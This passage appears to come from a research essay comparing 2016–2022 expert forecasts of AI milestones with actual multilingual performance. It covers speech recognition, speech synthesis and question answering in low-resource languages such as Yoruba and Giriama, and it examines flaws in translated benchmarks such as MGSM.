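For *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), Sanni and colleagues recorded 50 simulated conversations in African-accented English, some of them between doctors and patients. Leading systems did more than 10% worse on these than on conversations between native speakers. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested more than 100 African accents of English and covered fields such as law, finance and call centres. Commercial systems were accurate on clear speech, but their accuracy varied a lot by country and field. Many systems also transcribed words nobody had said. Both tests are in English, which has by far the most training data, so a lack of English audio cannot explain these results.

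The same problem occurs within other large languages. Javed and colleagues built *Lahaja* (2024), a Hindi test containing read and spontaneous speech from 132 speakers in 83 districts of India. They found that existing open and commercial systems performed poorly on it. A system they trained themselves did better, but it still made more errors with speakers from the south and north-east, where Hindi is often a second language. A single error rate for Hindi, measured on people reading prepared sentences, would not show these weaknesses.

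Many people in India and Africa also mix languages within a sentence, which makes even the scoring difficult. A Hindi speaker may use the English word "school", which a transcriber could write in either the Latin or the Devanagari script. If the system and the transcriber use different scripts, the word error rate counts a correct word as a mistake. Diwan and colleagues' *Multilingual and Code-Switching ASR Challenges for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2021) therefore also reports a score that accepts either script. Their basic system had a word error rate of about 32% on mixed Hindi–English and Bengali–English lectures. Newer systems are surely better, but the tests still don't reflect how people talk. *CS-FLEURS* (2025) covers 113 language pairs but uses real voices for only 14, and those speakers read machine-written sentences aloud.

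Some of these failures could be fixed with a modest amount of transcribed speech. *How Much Speech Data Is Necessary for ASR in African Languages?* (2025) reports that Whisper's word error rate in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, fell below 13% after additional training on 50 hours of transcribed speech, and below 10% with 200 hours. In a separate analysis of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, the researchers traced 38.6% of the worst transcripts to noisy reference data, so the true error rate was probably somewhat lower than the measured one.

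If 200 hours of data is usually enough, decent transcription of clear speech was probably feasible, in the survey's sense, for hundreds of languages before anyone provided it. It is much less certain that the same amount of data would produce human-level transcription of accented speech in noise.

### Reading text aloud

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener couldn't tell the recording from a voice actor's. The combined forecast from 43 answers was nine years, or mid-2025. In 2019, the median was three years, or late 2022, among the 20 new respondents who named a year, and seven years among six recontacted respondents.

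English synthetic speech was already good. In late 2017 Google researchers reported that listeners rated speech from Tacotron 2 at 4.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings. In 2022 listeners showed no significant preference for human recordings over Microsoft's NaturalSpeech. Each system imitated one English speaker reading single sentences, and the judges were not experts in acting. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2022 that the milestone might be feasible but that nobody had run the test it describes. Levermore counted it as unmet in February 2023.

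AI speech probably became good enough to be mistaken for an actor's in short English passages between 2022 and 2024, which would make the 2016 forecast one to three years too late. Massively Multilingual Speech can read text aloud in 1,107 languages, but producing a voice is a much lower standard than being mistaken for an actor. For most of these languages, nobody has compared synthetic speech with an actor's.

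### Early, late or silent

Forecasters probably expected English transcription to arrive a little later than it did. The same is true of a few other languages with thousands of hours of training audio. Whisper made slightly fewer errors in Spanish than in English on FLEURS, so Spanish had no measurable lag behind English, at least on read speech.

Number of speakers was a poor guide to which languages would follow. Hindi is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, but the survey's forecast of early 2024 was too early for it if "a variety of accents" includes the accents of India, given the *Lahaja* results from that year.

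The surveys offered no forecast for low-resource languages. Using the date for English would have been too optimistic for most of them, since even in late 2025 the broadest system covered less than a quarter of living languages. The size of the error is unknown because the milestone compares the machine with a typical person, and researchers have rarely measured how well a typical person transcribes these languages. Few people write some of these languages, and there may be no agreed spelling against which to count mistakes.

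## Writing, answering and reasoning: what was predicted and what happened

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would write a school essay, answer several kinds of question and produce a best-seller. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into these dates:

| Milestone | Example | Answers | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | which poison oleander contains | 46 | August 2023 |
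| Write a history essay that gets a high grade in high school and passes plagiarism detectors | how whaling affected the industrial revolution | 42 | early 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | why lights dim when a microwave starts | 38 | spring 2026 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | whether the thylacine is extinct | 47 | mid-2026 |
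| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | none | 27 | 2049 |

None of these milestones specifies a language. Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in autumn 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and again specified no language. The surveys therefore contain no forecast of when AI would be able to write an essay in Vietnamese or answer a question in Hausa.

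### Essays and answers in English

In English, AI could write a good history essay within seven years of the survey. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-4 the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take in high school, and paid experienced graders to mark the essays. GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 in US history but only 2 in English language, which the milestone doesn't cover. Both exams combine essays with multiple-choice questions, so the marks don't measure essay writing alone. The milestone also required the essay to pass a plagiarism detector, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages, and newly generated text usually passes it.

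AI had probably reached the essay milestone in English by March 2023, nearly three years before the combined date of early 2026. The 20 respondents who named a year were much closer. Zhang and colleagues give their median as seven years, or 2023, with the middle half of the answers between four and ten years. Asterisk praised the respondents for expecting AI to write history essays in 2023, but if the combined date is used, the same survey looks like a clear underestimate of progress.

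The question-answering milestones are harder to score. An expert with a search engine will nearly always find out which poison oleander contains, so AI has little room to do better. By 2023 chatbots could search the web too, but they still made things up, so August 2023 may have been slightly early for "better than an expert". For questions with no definite answer, the survey asks only for "good answers". GPT-4 probably met that standard in 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast.

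The two milestones about factual questions also assume that the answers are on the internet, which makes them hard to interpret for languages other than English. Someone may ask in Wolof about home insurance when the only useful pages are in French. If the system is allowed to read French and reply in Wolof, the task is mostly translation. If it has to find the answer in Wolof, there may not be one, and an expert would fail too.

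### Predictions that small languages would be left behind

Language technologists made mostly gloomy predictions about small languages, and rarely attached dates to them. In 2012 META-NET, a European research network, published white papers in which more than 200 experts rated the technology available for 30 European languages in four areas: machine translation, speech, text analysis, and the supply of text and speech collections. Twenty-one languages got the lowest rating, which meant weak support or none, in at least one area. Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese got it in all four.

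META-NET warned that these 21 languages were in danger of "digital extinction". The best methods of the time learned from large collections of text and speech, and companies had little reason to pay for such collections in a language with a million or two speakers. META-NET expected the larger languages to pull further ahead unless public money supported the smaller ones.

András Kornai based the 2013 estimate of about 5% on how languages die offline. A dying language first loses some of its uses to a bigger one. Young people then see it as less prestigious, and eventually many of them speak it badly. Kornai argued that the same thing happens online when people text and search in another language, and that recordings and dictionaries do not reverse the decline. He sorted languages with a statistical model that used evidence such as the size of a language's Wikipedia and whether it had a spelling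 checker.

In 2020, Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes and placed about 88% of them in the lowest, the "left-behinds", which had almost no digital text. Researchers had recently begun training models on raw text before teaching them particular tasks. Joshi and colleagues expected this to widen the gap between languages, because a language without raw text would gain nothing from it. They thought bringing the left-behinds into the digital world would take an enormous and probably impossible effort.

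META-NET and Joshi and colleagues shared an assumption: that the quality of technology in a language depends mainly on the data in that language.

### GPT-4 in 26 languages

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 in March 2023 did not fit that assumption well. The company tested the model on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. It translated the questions into 26 other languages with a machine translation service. *GPT-4*, the page that announced the model, reports that the model scored higher in 24 of those languages than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in English.

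OpenAI compared GPT-4's score in each of the 26 languages with GPT-3.5's score in English, which was 70.1%. GPT-4 scored lower only in Marathi (66.7%) and Telugu (62.0%). *GPT-4 Translation*, an article in the trade publication Slator, reported that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 in 24 of the 26 languages, as though GPT-3.5 had done better in the other two.

Google's Flan-PaLM had already outscored GPT-3.5 on this test. Achiam and colleagues list its English score as 75.2%, which was the best English result five months before GPT-4. GPT-4 beat that score in only 19 of the 26 languages, but those included Swahili, Welsh and Icelandic.

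To turn these scores into lags, we need the dates at which English reached the same levels. Published English scores on MMLU rose as follows:

| Date | Model | English score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | about 67% |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 69.3% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 85.5% |

GPT-4 scored 62.0% in Telugu. English was still below that in December 2021 and above it by the end of March 2022, so Telugu was between 12 and 15 months behind when GPT-4 came out. The same method gives these results for other languages:

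| Language | GPT-4's score, March 2023 | English passed this score between | Language lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latvian | 80.9% | October 2022 and March 2023 | under 5 months |
| Swahili | 78.5% | October 2022 and March 2023 | under 5 months |
| Thai | 71.8% | April and October 2022 | 5 to 11 months |
| Telugu | 62.0% | December 2021 and March 2022 | 12 to 15 months |

These lags are short partly because English was improving fast. Telugu was 23.5 points behind English, but English had gained about 25 points in 15 months. The figures also depend on publication dates. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 about a year before it announced GPT-4, but most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT in November 2022. A language in which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5's English score was therefore less than a year behind English by the date of training, or less than four months behind by the date of wide public use.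 Errors in the machine translations probably lowered some scores, which would make the true lags shorter.

META-NET's fears look exaggerated for the languages it rated lowest. GPT-4 scored 80.9% in Latvian and 76.5% in Icelandic, though no company had built a large model specifically for either. The white papers may have helped to prevent what they warned about. Iceland's government later paid for a national language technology programme and worked with OpenAI on GPT-4's Icelandic. But such a programme can't explain the result for Welsh or Swahili. The better explanation is that models can apply much of what they learn in one language to another.

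### Languages that were not on the list

OpenAI's 26 languages were a favourable sample. All had machine translation good enough to produce the test, and Swahili was the only African language apart from Afrikaans and Arabic. A year later, OpenAI published results for five African languages in GPT-4o's system card, a document describing the developer's tests of the model. Human translators had translated several hundred school science questions from a test called ARC-Easy into each language. Most questions have four options.

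| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80.3% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 62.1% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 27.4% | 71.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Yoruba | 27.3% | 31.7% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 did well in Swahili but was hardly better than guessing in the other four languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Someone who read only the March 2023 announcement could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 worked in most widely spoken languages, but would have been badly wrong about those of West Africa. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, far below the guessing rate. A score that low usually means that the model often failed to answer in the required form.

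*MEGA* (2023), an early comparison of models across many languages, reports similar gaps between languages. When asked which of two sentences was the likelier cause or effect of an event, GPT-4 scored 94.4% in Swahili and 93.2% in Haitian Creole, but 58.6% in Quechua, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers translated the Quechua questions into English by machine, the score rose to 85.8%. The model could evidently reason about the events well enough but had trouble reading Quechua. A developer who added a translation step could have offered usable Quechua answers well before a model could handle the language directly.

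Scores in Hausa rose by almost 47 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In March 2023, a forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 would have expected a gain of a few points.

Swahili is an example of a lag that grew after a good start. GPT-4 scored 83.5% in Swahili, between the English scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so among OpenAI's models Swahili was at most four months behind English in March 2023. Fourteen months later, GPT-4o scored 86.5% in Swahili, which was still between those two English scores. Swahili was now 14 to 18 months behind, although the gap in points had grown only from 6.2 to 8.3.

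### Latvian and Giriama

*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models of autumn 2024 on 112 MMLU questions in English, Latvian and Giriama. Latvian has about 1.75 million speakers. Giriama, a Bantu language, has about 700,000 on the coast of Kenya, few of whom write it much. Translation software repeatedly misidentified Giriama as Swahili, so a native speaker translated the questions by hand.

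The models averaged 83.6% in English, 74.3% in Latvian and 47.6% in Giriama. Etori and colleagues point out that the 9.3-point gap between English and Latvian is about two-thirds of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English. The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, lost fewer than three points in Latvian, while Mistral Large 2 lost almost 20. A forecaster needs to specify whether a date is for the best model or for one that a school or small company is likely to use.

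A score based on only 112 questions can easily be off by several points. A larger version of *LAG-MMLU* (2025) has about 500 questions, judging by its standard errors. On that version, the full o1 model, released in December 2024, scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama.

The same set of questions gives a lag for Latvian. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 scored exactly 88.8% in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and an upgraded version in October, so Latvian was about two to six months behind, depending on which version first reached that score. Its lag had been under five months in March 2023, so Latvian had stayed close behind English for almost two years.

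For Giriama, even the weakest English score in the comparison is too high, so we have to go back to the published scores on the full test. English passed 70.8% between April and October 2022. Counting from there to December 2024 gives

lag ≈ 26 to 32 months

or somewhat more than two years. A sampling error of four points in either direction barely changes this, because English went from 67% to 75% within seven months of 2022. The larger uncertainty is that the English scores come from all 14,000 questions and from slightly different instructions to the model.

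The languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class are much like Giriama, with a largely oral tradition and little digital text. A score of 70.8% is high for such a language. It is about what the best models achieved in English in mid-2022, and nobody had to build a system specifically for the language. "Probably impossible" was too pessimistic for reading a question and choosing an answer, at least in a language related to a larger one such as Swahili.

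### From 29 languages to the scores of 2026

*MMLU-ProX* offers a broader view. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, translated 11,829 harder questions into 28 languages with a language model, had professional translators check samples in some of them, and tested 36 models. Each question has up to ten options, so guessing gives only about 10%. The best scores in spring 2025 were:

| Language | Best score | Gap to English |
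| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80.7% | |
| Spanish | 80.7% | none |
| Nepali | 78.9% | 1.8 points |
| Hindi | 78.7% | 2.0 points |
| Swahili | 75.0% | 5.7 points |
| Zulu | 67.3% | 13.4 points |
| Wolof | 58.6% | 22.1 points |
| Yoruba | 57.0% | 23.7 points |

The gap had almost disappeared for most of the 29 languages, and French, Indonesian and Serbian were slightly ahead of English. It was still above ten points in Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba, although Yoruba has more than twenty times as many speakers as Latvian.

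The six classes from 2020 predict this order poorly. Joshi and colleagues put Nepali one class below Yoruba because researchers had made less labelled data for it, yet Nepali's best score is almost 22 points higher. Nepali is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably helps a modern model more than a few labelled data sets would. The classes measured what a developer needed in 2020, when each task required its own training data in each language.

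In the languages where models do worst, scores vary widely from one model to another. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 were nearly equal in English, at 79.5% and 79.8%, but scored 58.6% and 43.2% in Wolof. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 24.1%. Reasoning at length before answering helped in some cases. DeepSeek-R1, which does this, scored 11.3 points higher in Wolof than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, although the two were equal in English. But when Xuan and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, its Yoruba score fell from 25.7% to 18.8%.

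Only a minimum lag can be calculated for Wolof and Yoruba. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English on these questions, more than the best model did in either language. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, so both languages were at least eight months behind. The true lag is probably much longer. GPT-4o did worse in English than in French (66.7%), which suggests a problem with how the test collected its English answers, and no older model in the comparison can be used to work out when AI first reached that score in English.

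By 2026, the best models scored close to the maximum on easier tests. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* ranks models on Global-MMLU-Lite, a shorter version of Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages. The best scores are 95% in English and 94% in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French. They come from models released in early 2026 or before, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

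Hindi's score of 94% comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 94% in English in November 2025. This gives a lag of at least three months, but that figure means little because rounding alone could change it by several months. Hindi was far behind English in speech recognition in 2022, but is now level with it for most purposes in answering written questions. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a language is equally far behind in every capability.

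The ranking covers 16 languages, including Yoruba and Burmese, and the best average across them is 93%. This average doesn't show that every low-resource language has caught up. If English scored 95% and 14 other languages scored 94%, the remaining language could score as low as 77% and the average would still be 93%.

### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing a sentence, so none of these scores measures whether it could write the history essay in the 2016 survey. When GPT-4 came out, Slator asked it for children's stories and poems in Telugu and Tamil, and found them well short of human writing. This was an informal trial of a model that is now very old, but it shows that GPT-4 did not write fluent Telugu prose even though it scored 62% on a knowledge test in the language.

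An essay needs, at a minimum, correct grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested whether models in 101 languages gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a copy with one wrong word ending. The largest model in each of six families scored 92% to 99% in the seven languages with the most web text, but 61% to 69% in the 36 with the least. Guessing would score 50%.

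That result looks worse than it is because the 36 languages include Gothic and Hittite, which nobody has spoken for centuries, and the models were fairly small, with public weights. The leading commercial models would probably do better. Even so, a model that often chooses the wrong verb ending will not get a high grade for an essay in that language.

Plenty of text in a language does not guarantee good comprehension either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested people and three models with questions about short scenarios in 12 languages. People's accuracy was between 94% and 98% in every language. GPT-4o reached 94% in Spanish and 92% in Catalan, but 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. The other two models, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, also scored lowest in Japanese.

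Japanese has far more text online than Catalan, and the best models' Japanese scores on *MMLU-ProX* were within four points of their English scores. A forecaster who relied on knowledge tests would have missed the problem. All three models are now out of date, so the figures are little evidence of what the best systems can do in Japanese today, but they show that the size of the language gap depends heavily on the task.

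Translated questions also test knowledge of the place they come from. One MMLU question asks what kind of ocean Columbus sailed, according to a nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", because it rhymes with "1492" in English. A correct answer in Giriama shows that the model has learned an American rhyme, which is of little use to a Giriama-speaking farmer in Kilifi County.

Global PIQA avoids this problem because speakers of more than 100 languages wrote its questions themselves. The questions are about everyday life, and many concern local food and customs. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 93.4%, according to Google figures repeated in the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*. The test's creators reported in 2025 that leading models did well overall but were up to 37 points less accurate in some low-resource languages. Because each question has two options, a drop that large brings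 a model most of the way down to the 50% expected from guessing.

A test in 100 languages leaves out more than 98% of the languages people speak. For most of these, nobody can calculate a gap or a lag, and claims about whether AI can write in them rest on a few people's impressions.

Kornai's estimate has held up better than META-NET's warning, partly because it concerns what speakers do. Five per cent of the world's languages is about 350. Speech recognition already covers far more than that, but speakers don't necessarily use it. Khanna and Li warn that better AI could even speed up the decline. A Giriama speaker who also knows Swahili will probably get better answers by asking in Swahili, and so has a reason to use Giriama a little less.

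## How English-centred testing shifted the expected dates

Suppose that in 2023 a Nigerian health ministry wanted to know when AI would answer patients' questions well in Yoruba. Its forecaster would have found very few Yoruba test results. Developers mostly published English scores, so the forecaster would have extended the English trend, perhaps adding a year or two for Yoruba. When the predicted date came, whoever checked the forecast would probably have relied on English evidence again.

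English-centred tests have already settled forecasts. An English-to-French translation score decided a question about matching professional translators, and Whisper's English results decided the transcription milestone. The choice of tests also matters when forecasts are made, because it determines which trend a forecaster can see.

### Which languages have tests

The largest count of tests is *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025). They collected about 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones based on their abstracts, and checked the rest by hand, keeping 2,024 that presented tests in languages other than English. They left out translation tests, training data and tests that combine text with images or sound.

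Although Wu and colleagues excluded English-only tests, English was still the most common language, appearing almost 1,000 times, or in nearly half of the papers if each paper counts once. Chinese, Spanish, French and German came next. Researchers in 148 countries contributed, but China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the tests.

Tests need an English version to measure a language gap, so including English is not a fault. A more serious problem is what the tests measure. In about two-thirds of the papers, systems only had to classify a text or choose an answer, and in 23.5% they only had to produce text. Yet writing made up 30% to 45% of chatbot requests in the six languages that Wu and colleagues examined. Only 4.5% of the tests were about health, so the ministry would probably not have found one in Yoruba.

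Wu and colleagues also found that 61.4% of the tests were not translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 sets of benchmarks covering 219 languages and found that 56% of the material was translated from English. These results can both be true because the two teams counted different things. Wu and colleagues counted papers, so a test translated into 40 languages counted once, the same as a test written in Hindi. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted every language version separately, so the translated test counted 40 times. Many benchmarks are native-authored, but most of those cover few languages, so anyone who wants to compare a lot of languages has to use translations.

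Machines often translate the tests. For *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann set up a public website that tests current models in up to 200 languages. They started with existing tests and used Google's translation software to add missing versions for the 100 most widely spoken languages.

| What the test measures | Languages in the largest existing version | Versions added by machine translation |
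| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, and sorting sentences by topic | 200 | none |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42 | 61 |
| School science (ARC) | 31 | 94 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20 | 73 |

Test coverage is very good for translation, where human translators did the work, but much weaker for knowledge and reasoning. Of the 100 most widely spoken languages, 61 had no usable version of the best-known knowledge test until Pomerenke and colleagues made one by machine translation. Some of the existing versions were machine translations too. If a model does badly in one of these languages, a forecaster can't easily tell whether the model or the translation caused the low score.

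The website also tests each model on only ten questions per task and language, to save money. A model that would get 80% right in the long run scores 70% or 90% nearly half the time on ten questions. Averages over many languages are still informative, but one model's score on one task in Yoruba can't be used to calculate a lag.

Even languages that have tests often have very few. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the ten best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 of 15 kinds of task, while 160 low-resource languages mostly had tests for one to three. For the least-resourced group, more than half of the material was for translation or classifying texts, and coding and following instructions made up about 1% each. They also reported that 36% of languages appear in only one data set, though they gave the count as 48, which would be 22%. Either way, dozens of languages have a single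 result that nobody can check against another test.

### Which scores developers publish

Measuring a trend requires scores from several successive models on the same test in the same language, which developers rarely provide. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that developers reported no multilingual test results for 35% of them. They also found that 93% of the possible pairings of a model with a multilingual test had no reported score. Developers almost never used the African and Indian tests that native speakers had written.

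A forecaster in March 2023 could follow English MMLU scores through five models in 15 months. For languages without such a trend, the forecaster would naturally use the English one, which meant either assuming no lag behind English or guessing its length.

A forecaster can also be too pessimistic about a language that has scores from only one or two early models, as Hausa did before models' performance in it improved sharply in 2024.

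### A gap that came from the test

Faulty tests can also make a language look further behind than it is. In November 2025, Google researchers published a clear example in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025). They used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, solved 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. It scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less text online than French, so the French result was suspicious.

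Part of the problem was the program that read the answers. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, as is usual in English. Many French texts use a comma for decimals and a full stop to separate thousands. If a model wrote two thousand as "2.000", the program read 2, and if it wrote twelve euros as "12,00", the program read 1,200. After Peter and colleagues changed how the program read numbers, GPT-5's French score rose by ten points.

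The other part came from errors in the questions. In one German version, the translator left out "not", so the problem asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many weren't. In another, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost five times less. Some of the English originals were faulty too, including one that described Kim's housekeeping business and then asked how much profit Lucas would make. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions and corrected the translations.

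| GPT-5's score | English | French | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| With better reading of numbers | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| With corrected questions as well | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The remaining gap of 1.2 points amounts to three questions. The effect was even larger in Bengali for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. It often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program could not read. Its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the program could read them, and to 91.2% with the corrected questions.

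These faults would have seriously distorted an estimate of the language lag. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% in English on the larger set from which the 250 problems come. The best French score on the original test, DeepSeek V3's 91.2%, was slightly lower. Someone who trusted the test in November 2025 would have concluded that French was more than two and a half years behind English in school mathematics, when French was probably level with English or nearly so.

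The correction method makes the final result look slightly better than it should. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini retranslate them, and kept retranslating or rewording each one until models could solve it. A test repaired this way will show almost no gap for strong models, even if a few of the original failures were real. This objection doesn't apply to how numbers were read, which accounts for more than half of the French gap. It is also weak against the translation errors that Peter and colleagues quote, which plainly change the answer.

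Weaker models still had gaps between languages on the corrected test. GPT OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI with public weights, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The strongest models now solve nearly everything on the test, so it can no longer show whether they are worse at harder mathematics in Swahili. Peter and colleagues warn against concluding that language gaps have disappeared elsewhere.

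Memorisation can also distort the comparison. If a model has seen the English questions during training, its English score will be too high and the gap too large. Uppadhyay and colleagues asked seven models to pick the exact wording of a test question from among altered copies. The models succeeded on MGSM 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% in other languages, while guessing would give about 20%. However, a model that has memorised an English answer can sometimes use it for the translated question, which would raise its score in the other language and narrow the gap.

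### Gaps that the usual tests miss

Most of these tests have fixed questions with short answers. A functional test instead uses templates or instructions whose results a program can check. A mathematics template might describe someone buying mangoes and oranges. The program changes the name and numbers each time and calculates the new answer, so a model can't succeed by remembering the old one. Other functional tests ask for writing that meets a condition, such as a minimum length or a particular closing phrase.

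Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, translated two English functional tests into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba, and had native speakers check the translations. They measured each model's gap as the difference between its scores in its best and worst languages. For Aya Expanse 32B, which Cohere promotes for its multilingual abilities, the gap across English, French and Spanish averaged 5.9 points on fixed tests but was 25.9 points on the instruction-following test.

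The fixed tests measured knowledge, reading and mathematics, while the functional test measured whether a model could write what someone asked for. A model may be much worse at that kind of writing in French, so the fixed tests did not necessarily understate the same gap by 20 points.

Ojewale and colleagues compared similar tasks only in mathematics, and there the gap could shrink. For Qwen3-8B, it was 14.4 points across the three languages on MGSM and 8.6 on the functional version. The faulty French questions in MGSM may be part of the reason. All six models were fairly small, so the leading commercial models probably have smaller gaps.

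A forecaster who saw a six-point gap might reasonably have expected French users to get nearly the same service as English users, but the gap would have been four times as large for drafting a letter to a set length and format.

A gap between languages can also go unnoticed because a multilingual test may measure something other than language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of leading open-weight models. They ranked almost the same on a translated mathematics competition as on an English one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation between a test of regional knowledge and an English knowledge test was 0.83. When one model got translated mathematics problems wrong in French, Russian or Thai, the cause was always faulty reasoning rather than a misunderstood question.

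If developers make a model better at mathematics, its scores on mathematics tests will rise in every language it can read. A forecaster may take a higher score in Thai as a sign that the model's Thai has improved, though it may write Thai no better than before.

To measure writing more directly, Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate an English text into other languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 for high-resource languages but below 50 for low-resource ones. A usable translation scores about 80. The method has two weaknesses: meaning may be lost in the translation back into English, and a text can keep its meaning while sounding unnatural. But a difference of almost 40 points is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

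### Do the scores match what users think?

Both teams also compared test scores with votes on LMArena, a website where people ask a question and choose the better of two models' answers. Wu and colleagues found that MGSM rankings agreed closely with the votes, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86 in five languages. But Skorobogat and colleagues found no agreement for translated competition mathematics (−0.09) and a slightly negative correlation for regional knowledge (−0.26).

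The choice of models probably explains most of the difference. Wu and colleagues compared 30 models, some much better than others at almost everything, so nearly any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. Skorobogat and colleagues deliberately chose six of similar strength. Translated tests can therefore show that one generation of models is better than the last, but may be useless for choosing between this year's leading models. With only six models, one or two changes of rank would also alter the correlation a lot.

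Wu and colleagues conclude instead that tests need to be local. In Chinese, a test made from real Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. The comparison is fair but covers only one local test in one language. Machine-translated science questions in Chinese reached 0.82 and translated mathematics questions 0.86, both higher than the Chinese exams. The subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as where the questions come from.

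All the votes were in high-resource languages. Neither study shows whether any test's scores match the opinions of Yoruba or Amharic speakers, whom a misleading score could harm most.

### Were forecasters simply bad at dating AI?

Forecasters also got many dates for English wrong, and neglect of other languages cannot explain those errors. English-centred testing may therefore explain less of the misjudgement than it seems to.

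The 2016 survey did fairly well overall. Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which compares the probability *p* that someone gave an event with the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so they were not clearly too cautious or too bold about AI as a whole. But they did only slightly better than someone who always answers 50%, and Levermore's score for them rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two milestones.

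In June 2023, Asterisk similarly found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the 2016 respondents expected and six later. The early ones included transcription and two kinds of question answering, as well as writing simple programs and reconstructing a scene from video. The late ones included folding laundry, telephone banking and several games. Both groups included tasks that involve language.

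The 2022 survey's forecasts look far less accurate. Asterisk counted nine milestones that came before the respondents' median date and none that came after it. For eight of the nine, respondents had put the chance of such an early date below 10%.

"None later" means little here because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The count of nine early milestones is also too low by the article's own standards. Its scoring of the 2016 survey counts transcription and the video task as achieved, but its scoring of the 2022 survey omits both. Including them brings the count to eleven.

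Five of these eleven involve no human language: grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, reconstructing a scene from video, sorting lists, writing simple programs and playing poker. A shortage of tests in languages such as Yoruba can't explain why respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019, three years before the survey.

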